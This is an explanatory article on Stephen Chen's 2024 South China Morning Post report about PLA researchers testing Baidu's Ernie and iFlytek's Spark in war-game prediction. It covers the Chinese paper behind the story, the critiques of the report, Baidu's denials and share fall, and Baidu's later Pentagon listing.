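# Stephen Chen's 2024 report on Chinese military researchers and commercial language models

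## What the report claimed

In *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, published in the South China Morning Post on 12 January 2024, the journalist Stephen Chen reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected an experimental AI system to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. He wrote that the laboratory did this so that the system could learn how human enemies behave. Baidu denied any partnership with the researchers, its Hong Kong shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day, and the newspaper changed a central sentence of the story. A critic then examined the Chinese research paper behind the story and argued that no such system existed.

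Chen is the science news editor of the newspaper, a Hong Kong daily, and has worked there since 2006. The newspaper's own profile of Chen (2026) mentions a long run of exclusives on Chinese research, some of it secret or highly controversial. Chen typically starts from a paper in a Chinese-language journal that few readers abroad would open, names the lead researcher, quotes or paraphrases the findings, and adds military or political background. In November 2025, for example, Chen based a story about a gold deposit in Xinjiang on a paper published eleven days earlier, and in January 2026 a story about a rifle-firing drone on a peer-reviewed study of its flight trials. This method brings obscure work to English-speaking readers, but they depend on one journalist's reading of a technical text.

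### War games and language models

A war game is a simulated conflict that officers use to test plans or train commanders. In the computer version, a red side and a blue side move units across a map under fixed rules in a set scenario. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, trace the modern form to 1811 and explain why war games are hard for programs that have mastered other games. Each side sees only what its units can see, whereas Go players see the whole board. The two sides also have unequal forces, whereas Go players have the same kind of pieces. Destroyed units do not return, and random numbers, like throws of dice, help decide the result of each attack.

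People are harder still to simulate. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese review that described imitating intelligent human behaviour as the main difficulty of war gaming. A program that learns by playing against itself finds winning strategies, but a planner also wants to know what a real opponent would do, and real opponents misread reports, stick to habits and bluff.

The PLA (the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) has not fought a major conflict since its war with Vietnam in 1979. According to *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), an analysis from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, China has turned to AI war games and predictive models to make up for its lack of combat experience.

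Large language models look like a way to bring human behaviour back into war games. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and produce a written answer to a written request, called a prompt, which for some models can include an image. Because the training text includes histories, news reports and novels, a model can give a plausible account of how a general or a government might act without anyone having programmed rules for them. Chen made the same argument for using Ernie and Spark, saying that cunning enemies can deceive a machine, and that a model trained on most of what people write about themselves might help the machine to understand those enemies.

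Some Chinese military writers have similar plans. According to a 2025 article from NDU Press, the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, they expect AI to arrive in phases. At first, commanders would ask a model about similar wars in history. Later, the model would draft reconnaissance plans, firing plans and even whole operational plans.

### The claims

The central claim was in Chen's second paragraph. It originally said that a research laboratory of the Strategic Support Force, the PLA branch then responsible for space, cyber, intelligence and electronic warfare, had "forged a physical link" between its AI system and two commercial models, Ernie and Spark. The amended version says the laboratory "has tested" its system on them. The original sentence is quoted in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, a long criticism of the story in Pekingnology, a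 newsletter about China, and a Newsday news report confirms the phrase.

The two wordings describe very different things. A physical link suggests a dedicated connection between a military system and the companies' computers, which would be hard to build without the companies' knowledge. Anyone with an account can test something on a public chatbot. The headline kept the word "connects" after the change.

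According to Chen, the military AI takes in large amounts of sensor data and reports from front-line units, turns them into descriptive text or images, and passes these to the commercial models. Once the models confirm that they have understood, the military AI writes further prompts to go deeper into tasks such as combat simulations. Chen called the process "completely free of human involvement". This is the most demanding technical claim in the story, because it requires a working military program that can process a model's answer, generate the next prompt and send it without an operator.

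Chen cited a simulated US invasion of Libya as evidence that the arrangement produced results. (Chen dated the scenario to 2011, although the forces in the Chinese paper are those of 1986.) The military AI supplied details of both sides' weapons and deployments, and after several rounds of dialogue the models "successfully predicted" the next American move. Chen did not say what the prediction was or how the researchers judged its success, so readers could not tell whether it was more than a safe guess. The story did include one reservation from Sun Yifeng, the project's lead scientist, and Sun's team, which is hard to reconcile with an impressive prediction. They said Ernie's forecasts were sometimes vague, giving a broad outline of an attack without the specifics that commanders need.

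Chen wrote that the team addressed this by having the military AI draw a detailed map of a battlefield, which Spark then analysed. In his account, the results improved so much that the models' reports and predictions met the requirements of practical use. Chen did not say what those requirements were either.

Two further claims made the story bigger. Chen wrote that Sun had acknowledged disclosing only the tip of the iceberg, and had left out important experiments on how military and commercial models could learn from past failures and teach each other new skills. A reader who accepts this will take every missing detail as a sign of hidden work. Chen also wrote that the Chinese military had publicly confirmed for the first time that it uses commercial language models. "Confirmed" is a strong word for an article by academics at a military university, and Chen cited no statement from the defence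 ministry or any commander. Even so, Pekingnology conceded that the claim is true if "use" covers giving a model a prompt and reading the answer.

### What supported the story

Chen had grounds for writing about this work. Sun and three colleagues published under their own names and the name of the PLA's Information Engineering University. "Research on situation awareness agent based on large models" came out in December 2023 in *Command Control & Simulation*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal belongs to a research institute of China's state shipbuilding group, which builds for both the navy and civilian customers. The researchers named both commercial models and described their work with them as experiments.

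Sun and several co-authors had already published on programs that play war games, including a 2022 article on land combat. Yin and colleagues also list a war-game program from the Information Engineering University, Breeze 1.0, among the stronger Chinese entries. It chooses its tactics from a library that its developers prepared for each scenario. Sun's university therefore did have some kind of military AI of its own by January 2024, but Chen offered no evidence that Breeze 1.0 or any other program had ever exchanged a message with Ernie or Spark.

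Chen also hedged, which counts in the story's favour. He wrote in the South China Morning Post that military information facilities generally have no direct connection to civilian networks, for security reasons. He added that Sun's team had given no details of the link and had stressed that the work was preliminary and for research purposes. A careful reader could have worked out from this that the connection was Chen's inference. But Chen still took the link for granted and treated only its details as unknown.

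### The anonymous warning

The story ends with a computer scientist in Beijing who asked not to be named because the issue was sensitive. The scientist considered military use of AI inevitable but urged extreme caution. The scientist said current language models were more powerful than any before them and could be dangerous with unrestricted access to military networks and confidential knowledge about equipment. Without care, the scientist added, the scenario of the *Terminator* films might come true.

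The comment is the opinion of a scientist whose expertise nobody outside the newspaper can check. Chen did not say whether the scientist had read Sun's paper or knew anyone on the project, so the comment cannot count as testimony about what the laboratory did. The scientist was also speaking conditionally, about a model with unrestricted access to military networks, whereas in Chen's account information flows from the military system to the commercial models. The more immediate danger there would be a leak, because whatever a user sends to a public chatbot reaches the servers of the company that runs it. The scientist's general advice is sensible, and a researcher in Beijing has obvious reasons to want anonymity. But the comment does not establish that a link existed, though a reader who meets it at the end of the story may well think it does.

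### AlphaWar and the AI commander

Chen had already covered AI in Chinese war games in February 2023, when *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* described a program called AlphaWar. It was developed by the Institute of Automation in Beijing, which is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not the PLA. Chen wrote that experienced military strategists had played many rounds with or against AlphaWar without recognising it as a machine. Its developers therefore said it had passed the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. Chen also reported that the program trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons.

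The source was a survey of the whole field by Yin and colleagues, which includes a short passage on AlphaWar. The developers trained the program partly on examples and partly by having it play against itself, and in 2020 it passed a Turing test in matches against "professional-level players" (translated from the Chinese). The passage doesn't give the number of judges or games, or the rate of correct guesses. According to the survey, AlphaWar was used in competitions. One chart compares five of its skills, including use of terrain and reaction speed, with those of the top-ranked human in a test tournament. The institute also runs a website where programs and people can play one another.

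A summary of Chen's story in Times News (2023) said it was unclear why the news had taken more than two years to come out. Part of the delay was ordinary publishing time, since the journal received the survey in June 2021, accepted it that September and published it in 2023. The summary also said that AlphaWar's developers had suggested language models similar to ChatGPT might improve their program and others like it. Eleven months later, Chen reported that Sun's team had put much the same idea into practice.

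In the third story, *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, published in June 2024, Chen described a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. The program held supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. Its makers confined it to the laboratory. Chen explained that outside the simulation, only the Central Military Commission of the Communist Party has the authority to mobilise the PLA. Similarly, War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, studied articles from the PLA's official newspaper and found that their writers consistently present AI as an assistant to human commanders.

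Judging by Casawi's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a close rewrite of Chen's story, the researchers built the virtual commander because large simulations need a senior officer to react to unexpected events, and the PLA has few to spare. The virtual commander could stand in for these officers as often as the researchers liked. They could adjust its personality, initially that of a calm and seasoned strategist, and they capped its memory so that it would forget things as people do.

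The paper behind this story, *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), was printed the following year in the same journal as Sun's. In the abstract, Jia, Ming and Ge define a virtual commander, construct a framework for one and design models of its thinking and behaviour, for simulations that run without people. They call the result a feasible solution. They mention no war games there that the commander had fought, while Chen wrote of a program already "learning and growing fast" in virtual wars.

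## What the Chinese paper contains

Chen's only documentary source for the January 2024 story was an article in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. *Research on situation awareness agent based on large models*, by Sun Yifeng, Liao Shufan, Wu Jiang and Li Fulin, proposes a design for a program that would read the state of a battlefield and forecast what happens next. It also describes three short exchanges with commercial chatbots. The journal published the article online in December 2023 and in print in 2024 (volume 46, issue 2, pages 1 to 7).

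Users in Hong Kong and Taiwan got a "404" error from the paper's online link, which still worked from mainland China, according to OODA Loop's news brief *Baidu Sinks Most Since 2022 Despite Denying Links to PLA AI*. The brief gives no cause for the error, which could have come from deliberate blocking or a fault. A public catalogue carries the abstract in Chinese and English, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on Pekingnology's long extracts, printed in Chinese with English translations, for the body of the paper.

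### The proposed agent

The Chinese word for a military situation, *taishi*, combines *tai*, the current state of the battlefield, and *shi*, the direction in which it is moving. Sun and his co-authors want a machine to learn how one leads to the other by playing through simulated battles. It would then suggest several ways a real battle might develop, and people would make the final decision. The researchers call this machine a situation awareness agent. An agent here is a program that works towards a goal in steps and adjusts to the results.

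The design has four parts: memory, planning, execution and evaluation. Memory follows a scheme from human psychology. Sensory memory holds what the agent currently perceives, working memory holds the prompt, and long-term memory holds general knowledge. The planning part turns the agent's perceptions into a prompt and gets a plan from the answer. The evaluation part judges whether the plan is feasible, and the execution part carries it out. Before a battle, the evaluation part could also test plans in a virtual environment and correct the agent's knowledge. After the battle, the agent would revise its long-term memory based on what happened.

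This design uses a language model as its long-term memory. Sun and colleagues compare the model to a database that a user searches with prompts instead of keywords. The comparison is useful but loose, because a language model doesn't return a stored entry but composes plausible text that may correspond to nothing it was trained on. That flexibility is part of the attraction for forecasting, since there are no records of future battles, but it also means that a commander reading the answer cannot easily tell which parts are invented.

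The authors consider two other kinds of long-term memory. One is a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text. The other is a "large sequence model", which would learn from successive states of a battlefield much as a language model learns from successive words. Sun's team had outlined such a model in a 2023 conference paper. They mainly addressed how to divide a battle into word-like units, and wrote that how to train the model still needed study.

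The trials used very little of this design. A general-purpose language model stood in for the long-term memory, and the authors reduced planning to taking the model's output as the opponent's next action, so the "agent" was hardly more than the chatbot itself. The method they describe does not include the military AI that, in Chen's account, conversed with a commercial model.

### Ernie and the raid on Libya

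In the first exchange, the researchers asked Ernie to plan an American air attack on Libya. The prompt listed the Libyan forces, including brigades of SA-2 and SA-3 anti-aircraft missiles on either side of Tripoli; the American forces, including 24 F-111F bombers; and the key targets, including Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters and residence at the Aziziyah barracks. The researchers told Ernie to assume that the Americans would attack in two phases, first destroying Libya's air defences and then hitting the key targets in a mass strike. Finally, they asked for the route of the American reconnaissance in the first phase.

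The targets and phases were already settled, so Ernie had little left to predict except which aircraft would do which tasks and what route they would take. The part of its answer printed in the paper gave no route. It assigned half of the F-111Fs and half of the EF-111A jamming aircraft to reconnaissance, and half of the F-111Fs and half of the A-6E attack aircraft to strikes on missile launchers. It added radar and tanker aircraft, along with numbers of planes from two aircraft carriers, the *America* and the *Coral Sea*. It also noted that each F-111F would have two pilots, a detail that would not help anyone plan a defence.

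The forces in the prompt match Operation El Dorado Canyon, the American raid of April 1986. According to *Historical highlight*, an account by USAFE-AFAFRICA, the US Air Force's command for Europe and Africa, 24 F-111Fs took off from England, the same number as in the prompt. Six were spares and turned back, and the rest attacked together with aircraft from the *America* and the *Coral Sea*. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the Aziziyah barracks among the raid's five targets and notes that Gaddafi had a residence there. Chen's date of 2011 cannot be right, because the United States had retired both carriers and its F-111s long before then.

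Yuxuan Jia, who contributed a critique of the paper to Pekingnology, objected that accounts of the 1986 raid may well have been in Ernie's training text. If so, Ernie could have repeated the outcome without forecasting anything. An invented battle, or one too recent for the training data, would have been a fairer test.

Ernie's plan was a poor match for the real raid, so recall cannot have helped it much. The F-111Fs bombed targets in and around Tripoli. *40th Anniversary of El Dorado Canyon*, published by DVIDS, the American military's media service, credits A-7E and EA-6B aircraft from the carriers with suppressing Libya's radars and missile batteries. The A-6Es, which Ernie had sent against missile launchers, bombed a barracks and an airfield. Ernie was right that E-2C radar aircraft, tankers and two carriers would take part, but the authors cut a large part of the prompt when they printed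 it, and the missing lines may have mentioned all of these. The two phases were also less separate than the prompt implied. The U.S. Air Force's *1986* puts the start of the jamming at 6:54 pm, Washington time, and the first strikes at 7:00.

Sun and colleagues wrote that Ernie could predict how the opponent would divide tasks among its aircraft, but that the tasks were rather general and included little detail about individual planes. Chen's claim that the models "successfully predicted" the next American move may be based on this passage. If so, he repeated the praise and added that the prediction was successful. In Pekingnology's extracts, Sun and colleagues never compare Ernie's answer with what the Americans did in 1986, which is the obvious way to establish that a prediction succeeded.

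For the second exchange the authors changed sides. They asked Ernie how Libya should respond if it learned of the American deployment. Ernie suggested these measures:

- concentrating anti-aircraft missiles around likely targets such as Tripoli and Benghazi
- firing anti-ship missiles at the carriers
- jamming American aircraft
- using ground troops to resist a landing
- cooperating with countries such as Russia

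The scenario was an air raid, so a landing was barely relevant. In 1986, Libya would have had to turn to the Soviet Union. On the missiles, Pekingnology asked why anyone would need an AI to recommend air defences for a capital city.

The authors were disappointed too. They saw some ability to forecast, but concluded that answers like these could not give a commander situation awareness. They wanted predictions that covered several phases and branched into alternatives, so that a commander could prepare for a small number of likely developments. Those predictions have to be definite, because the Americans would face different problems depending on whether Libya moved its missiles to Benghazi or kept them in Tripoli. Advice to strengthen air defences in both cities fits almost any course of events, so it doesn't narrow the possibilities.

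### Spark and the Gulf War map

In the third exchange, the authors tried to get a more specific answer. They turned a map from what they called a classic battle into an image, gave it to Spark, and asked it to summarise the next actions of six forces fighting Iraq. The battle was the ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War. Pekingnology found two maps in public sources with the same arrows, lines and parachute symbols. Arrows on a campaign map normally show where the forces went, so if these did, Spark only needed to read the answer from the image.

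The model read the map badly. The table compares the model's answer with the movements described in *One Hundred Hours*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war. The table leaves out a US 3rd Marine Division, which appears in the prompt but not among the attacking forces in that chapter.

| Force | Spark's answer | Movement or plan in February 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| XVIII Airborne Corps | Towards Basra | North to the Euphrates valley, then east against Iraq's Republican Guard |
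| VII Corps | Towards Hafar al-Batin | North into Iraq, then a right turn and an attack east into Kuwait |
| I Marine Expeditionary Force | Towards Hafar al-Batin | Directly towards Kuwait City |
| Joint Arab forces | Towards Basra | North into Kuwait |
| Kuwaiti and Saudi forces | Towards Hafar al-Batin | North into Kuwait |

Hafar al-Batin is a Saudi town behind the line from which the coalition attacked. It lies in the Wadi al Batin, a long dry valley. *Readying for the Storm*, another chapter of the Army's history, describes how most of VII Corps had assembled around the valley by 3 February, three weeks before the ground attack. Spark's answers would therefore have moved the coalition's main armoured force back towards its own assembly areas, and the Marines away from the city they were trying to reach. Only the answer for XVIII Airborne Corps is defensible, because Basra is in south-eastern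 Iraq and the corps was due to turn east.

This is also the one prediction that the authors quoted in their verdict. They wrote that the map had made the forecasts more specific and that this would help the agent achieve situation awareness. The forecasts were more specific, which made them easier to check, and most were wrong. In Pekingnology's translation of the verdict, the authors don't mention accuracy, and their claim is much weaker than Chen's statement that the results met the requirements of practical use.

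### The case against Chen's reading

Zichen Wang, a former journalist at Xinhua, China's state news agency, founded and runs the newsletter Pekingnology. By the time of the dispute, Wang had moved to the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing. Readers may want to consider that career, since the subject is a Chinese company's links to the army. But the newsletter printed the Chinese text beside its translations, so anyone who reads Chinese can check the argument for themselves. The post also stated that its author was not trading Baidu shares.

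The newsletter mainly argued that Chen had described a proposal as if it were a working system. In the abstract, Sun and colleagues propose a framework and discuss how large models might fit into it. In the conclusion, they call their work a preliminary idea and attempt, and they list quickly building training data for the agent's long-term memory as future work. Pekingnology also could not find the remark about "the tip of the iceberg" that Chen attributed to the paper.

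Its next point was that people had written the prompts. Chen's reading has some support in the paper here. The authors present the Libya trial as an experiment in prediction by an agent, and write that the agent describes the battlefield in natural language. A reader who saw only that sentence could easily think a military program was writing to Ernie. The following paragraph explains that the prompt was built from a description of the two sides' forces, but the Chinese sentence has no subject, so it doesn't specify who built it. The translator added the "[we]" in the English version.

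The researchers seem to have written the prompts themselves. Grammar alone does not settle this, but their account of their method supports it, because it describes Ernie as the agent's memory and mentions no other program that could have written them. Other journalists also read the paper this way. The Week's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024) reports that the researchers themselves gave Ernie prompts to produce simulated response plans for Libyan troops.

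The published map is the newsletter's strongest evidence. Chen wrote that the military AI had created a detailed map for Spark to analyse, but the authors wrote that they had converted an existing map into an image, and the newsletter found matching public copies. Chen was therefore wrong about the map's origin. The newsletter went too far, however, in saying that this conclusively proved human involvement in the whole process, since a program can submit an old map as easily as a new one.

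The argument about translation is more mixed. It concerns the Chinese term *quan zidong*, which Chen translated as "completely free of human involvement". Pekingnology preferred "of its own volition", and took this to mean a chatbot generating an answer and then using it as the next prompt. Chen's translation is closer, because *quan zidong* ordinarily means "fully automatic", and Jia translated the same passage using the phrase "automated process". But Chen wrongly applied the term to the trials. The authors used it to define their goal, which is to have machines work out the results of combat automatically, as a person would.

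Jia criticised the quality of the research. The authors stated no clear hypothesis, cut both the prompts and the answers, and set no criteria for judging a forecast, so nobody could repeat the trials or check the verdicts. Jia saw no excuse for the cuts, since the raid was decades old and the answers came from a public chatbot. These are serious faults in anything presented as an experiment, but most of the paper is a design proposal, and the authors were open about their disappointment with Ernie.

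The critique has errors of its own. Jia's translation of the sentence on method has "Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)" where the Chinese text has "LLM", for large language model. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, so the translation misleads English readers about what the authors tested. Jia also identifies the Libyan scenario as Operation Prairie Fire, the American naval operation off Libya in March 1986, but the F-111s and the targets in Tripoli belong to the April raid. The newsletter also translates a phrase as "1st and the Third Air Force" and calls this a typo in the original, but the "1st" is the Chinese numeral that opens a list. None of these errors makes Chen's account more accurate.

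### Other programs from the same team

Pekingnology argued in summary that there was no link because there was no military AI to begin with. The claim about the link is well founded, since the authors describe no connection between a military system and a commercial model, and their trials did not need one. The cuts in the prompts leave some doubt about details, but a missing list of aircraft is not evidence of a hidden program. The claim that there was no military AI is sound if it refers to the situation awareness agent, which the authors had only proposed. This does not mean that Sun's team or university had no military AI of any kind.

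The newsletter's list of the team's publications includes *Research on Learnable Wargame Agent Driven by Battle Scheme* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes an agent that would learn to play war games from a battle plan. The plan divides the battle into phases and limits the choices that the agent has to consider. Within those limits, a neural network first imitates existing knowledge and then improves by trial and error, with the aim of placing and coordinating pieces in ways that people would struggle to work out. One of the four authors belonged to PLA Unit 66389, and the others to the same university as the researchers who ran the Ernie trials.

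That article's abstract gives no results, so it is evidence of design work but not of how well the agent played. The university's existing war-game program, Breeze 1.0, is stronger evidence against a blanket denial.

Researchers at Nanjing University connected a language model to a war game. In *Self generated wargame AI*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put a model at the centre of a two-layer agent that issued and carried out orders in ordinary language inside a simulated battle (this Sun is Sun Yuxiang, not Sun Yifeng). They reported that it made clearly better decisions than commonly used programs trained by trial and error, and that its performance depended heavily on the prompt. The model's orders affected the game, whereas Ernie and Spark only had to answer questions.

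## How Baidu and iFlytek were affected

### From publication to correction

The South China Morning Post published Chen's story on Friday 12 January 2024. Baidu's Nasdaq shares fell 7% to $109.11 that day, Xu (2024) reported in *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. On Saturday Baidu issued its first denial, which the newspaper's amended story includes.

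On Monday 15 January, the next trading day in Hong Kong, Baidu's shares there closed 11.5% down at HK$100.50. It was their biggest fall since 2022, and Pekingnology put the loss in market value at HK$36 billion. Roughly half of Monday's fall had already happened in New York on Friday. Baidu's Hong Kong shares had ended the week at about HK$113.50, but Friday's price for its American shares, which each represent eight Hong Kong shares, was equivalent to about HK$106. By Wednesday the Hong Kong price was down to HK$96.80, according to the business technology site Verdict, though the wider market had also been falling.

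The newspaper first removed the reference to a "physical link" from its story and, as OODA Loop noted, gave no explanation. It probably did this before or during Monday's trading, because an early Bloomberg report on the sell-off, carried by Daily Maverick as *Baidu denies report of military ties after shares plummet*, already used the amended wording. The newspaper then added a correction note that acknowledged the original claim about Ernie and stated, "There is no dedicated line between the two."

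Pekingnology has given two different times for the note. The original critique put it at 6:04 pm on Monday, after the Hong Kong market had closed. A later post, *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, put it on Tuesday afternoon, some hours after the critique came out. The later time suggests that the critique might have prompted the correction.

The Monday date is right. Baidu (2024) already mentioned that the newspaper had "clarified and corrected" its report in a press release issued at 6:49 am New York time on Monday (7:49 pm in Hong Kong). Less than an hour later, Goldstein (2024) summarised the correction for MarketWatch in *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling*. The later Pekingnology post also misdates Monday as the 14th and Tuesday as the 15th. Pekingnology is the only source for the exact time of 6:04 pm, but that time is consistent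 with the other evidence.

The newspaper's correction left in place its claims that a military AI existed and that this AI wrote prompts without human involvement. The Chinese paper supports neither claim. The correction also didn't mention Spark, which the original sentence had covered.

### What Baidu denied

In its Saturday statement, Baidu said it had no affiliation or partnership with the university and did not know about the research project. It added that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the version available to everyone online.

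Baidu made a more formal denial to the Hong Kong stock exchange on Monday. Its *Response to Media Reports* (2024), issued by order of the board, denied any "business collaboration" with the paper's authors or their institutions, and any "tailored service" for them. It did not repeat the company's statement that it had no knowledge of the project.

Baidu never denied that Sun's team had used Ernie. In the filing, it said the researchers had written prompts and received answers through functions open to any user. This matches the trials in the paper, but Baidu took the description from the paper and did not say whether it had checked its own records for the researchers' accounts. Baidu denied having a contract with the university or providing it with a special version of Ernie, which leaves open the possibility that military researchers were among the chatbot's ordinary users.

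The filing also made Ernie look less important to the research than it was. Baidu listed Ernie last, after GPT-4 and three other models the paper mentions, and left out Spark, although the paper includes exchanges with only Ernie and Spark. The other four names probably come from the paper's table of well-known agents and the models they run on. Meng (2024) nevertheless wrote in *Baidu strongly refutes rumor surrounding Ernie bot in recent reports*, a story for the state-run China Daily, that the researchers had also used those four models.

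Baidu told China Daily that it had no collaboration with any military institution. This claim is much broader than the one in the exchange filing, which covers only the authors and their institutions. The Sun paper concerns a single university, so it can't confirm or refute the broader claim.

### Why investors feared sanctions

Shareholders were worried about how Washington would respond, and even those who doubted Chen's story might sell in case American officials believed it. The Week compared Baidu's position to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that the US has sanctioned and regards as an espionage risk. Steven Leung, an executive director at the broker UOB Kay Hian in Hong Kong, told Bloomberg that sentiment towards China was already weak, so "investors sell first no matter if the news is true or not".

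Analysts disagreed about how likely sanctions were. Alicia Yap of Citi told clients the market had probably overreacted, according to TipRanks' *Baidu selloff on SCMP article likely overreaction says Citi*. Wilson Jones, a defence analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that the US would probably impose sanctions and ban elected politicians and military personnel from using Baidu's products. Jones argued that developing military AI was part of the Strategic Support Force's mission and that the PLA paid for scholarships in the field. Those facts explain why the PLA would want a model like Ernie, but they don't show that Baidu had helped it get one.

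### iFlytek's silence

iFlytek appears to have made no public response. News agencies named the company alongside Baidu but carried no comment from it. The English-language news page of iFLYTEK for 16 January to 4 February 2024 has items on a visit from Beijing Sport University and a cooperation agreement in Yunnan, and nothing on Chen's story. A statement in Chinese, or one from the first weekend, would not appear there. Reports on Monday's trading gave no figure for iFlytek's shares, which trade in Shenzhen.

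iFlytek had less to lose from the story than Baidu did because it was already under the kind of restriction that Baidu's shareholders feared. The US Commerce Department had put iFlytek on its Entity List in October 2019, accusing it of involvement in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to a company on that list. The existing restriction may be why iFlytek's part in the story drew so little attention.

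### Is the maker of a public chatbot a partner?

In its defence, Baidu told China Daily that any person or organisation could register for Ernie and ask it questions, just as people use ChatGPT without saying where they work. On this view, a company becomes a partner when it knows what a customer is doing and helps, for example by adapting its product. Sun's team printed two exchanges with Ernie, which Baidu could hardly have noticed because Ernie had more than 100 million users by then. If two prompts made Baidu a military partner, OpenAI would also be a partner of any soldier who uses ChatGPT.

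OpenAI's example also shows that a company can set rules about military use. Global Times' *Baidu strongly denies rumor of link between its AI tool and China's* (2024) cited a report in The Intercept, published on the same Friday as Chen's story, that OpenAI had just dropped a broad ban on using ChatGPT for "military and warfare". Such a ban is hard to enforce against people who hide their work, but Sun's team published its research. Baidu did not say in its statements whether Ernie's terms allowed that research, or whether it would object to more research like it.

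Critics of Baidu's position point to military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology. In *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, O'Keeffe (2026) writes that Beijing uses this policy to require private companies to collaborate with the armed forces. If so, the absence of a contract in January 2024 is not very reassuring. The PLA could try a public model first and later demand the company's help, and the company would be unable to refuse.

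This is a serious argument about what Baidu might have to do in future, but it is weak evidence of what the company had done. As O'Keeffe notes, the policy could also in theory justify listing nearly any Chinese company with a presence in the US. John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for the Chinese technology company Tencent, objected that by the same logic Ford and GM would be American military companies.

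Baidu has the better argument about the Sun paper, because the paper describes nothing that needed the company's help. But Liu Dingding, a technology analyst in Beijing who criticised the coverage of Baidu in Global Times, said in the same article that military uses of Chinese language models "will definitely emerge in the future".

### The Pentagon list

American officials took a step against Baidu more than two years later. The 1260H list names companies operating in the US that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies. In late 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon had concluded that Baidu, Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and five other companies belonged on it. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, then wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, urging him to add them.

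In the letter, dated 18 December, Scott (2025) made these points against Baidu:

- It set up internal Communist Party committees in 2017.
- A surveillance platform used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang incorporates Baidu Maps.
- It bought high-performance computers from Sugon, a company under US sanctions for aiding China's nuclear weapons programme.
- The government chose it to lead a national AI laboratory.
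- It has a quantum research centre with institutions linked to the military.

Scott took most of this from an earlier letter by members of Congress. The quantum research centre comes closest to a direct military connection. The Sugon purchase made Baidu a customer of a military supplier, which is different from supplying the military. Scott did not mention Ernie or Chen's story.

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list that included Baidu, then withdrew it within minutes without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). O'Keeffe's sources said White House officials objected because the Pentagon had removed two Chinese memory chipmakers from the list. The version the Pentagon published on 8 June restored both chipmakers and kept Baidu.

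The Pentagon's stated reason for listing Baidu was that the company is affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees technology and industrial policy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (2026). The legal definition covers affiliation with the military and with certain other government bodies, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), so the Pentagon did not have to show that Baidu had ever worked for the PLA. There is no sign that Chen's report played any part in the decision. iFlytek was not among the 17 parent companies added in June.

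The immediate effects are limited. Since 30 June 2026 the law has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on its list. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy goods or services that include theirs, with an exception for components. Shareholders face a greater danger later. Within two years, the president must report to Congress on whether any Chinese company on the Pentagon's list qualifies for a separate Treasury list of companies whose shares Americans may not trade. The House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party has already called for American exchanges to delist the companies that the Pentagon named.

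Baidu (2026) responded on 9 June that it was neither a Chinese military company nor a contributor to military-civil fusion, and that its inclusion on the list was unjustified. It stressed that the list was not a sanctions list, would not affect its business and did not restrict trading in its shares. Baidu did not address the alleged affiliation with the ministry in the statement. Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would "categorically reject" the listing.

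Baidu's American shares were down 2.1% on the afternoon of 8 June, compared with a 7% fall on the day of Chen's story. The official designation hurt the share price far less than a newspaper report that its publisher soon corrected. This is probably because shareholders had expected the listing for months and could look up its consequences, whereas in January 2024 they had to guess what the US government might do.

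Baidu does not appear to have challenged its designation in court, but other companies have. WuXi AppTec, which carries out research and manufacturing for drug companies, sued on 11 June. Alibaba sued later that month, arguing that its designation had "no basis in fact or law" (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). CXMT, one of the two chipmakers, also sued (The Standard, *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*). As of 28 July, the court had not ruled on Alibaba's request for an injunction (Glicksman, 2026, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*). WilmerHale noted in June that the Pentagon had so far successfully defended its use of the list, under a standard of review that generally favours federal agencies.

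## What research papers reveal about military use

The dispute over Sun's paper raises the wider question of how much outsiders can learn about an army from what its academics publish. Some analysts read papers by PLA authors as early signs of what the military wants and is trying out. Others see many of these papers as weak academic exercises with little bearing on the systems soldiers use, and think news stories based on a single paper are misleading. These views are more compatible than they seem, because a paper can be good evidence that a team tried something but not that the PLA adopted it.

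### Nine stories and the papers behind them

Zichen Wang made the sceptical case at length in Pekingnology in 2025, comparing nine South China Morning Post science stories from roughly the previous year with the Chinese papers behind them. Wang named no reporters, saying only that a very small group had written most of the stories, so the review does not judge Chen in particular.

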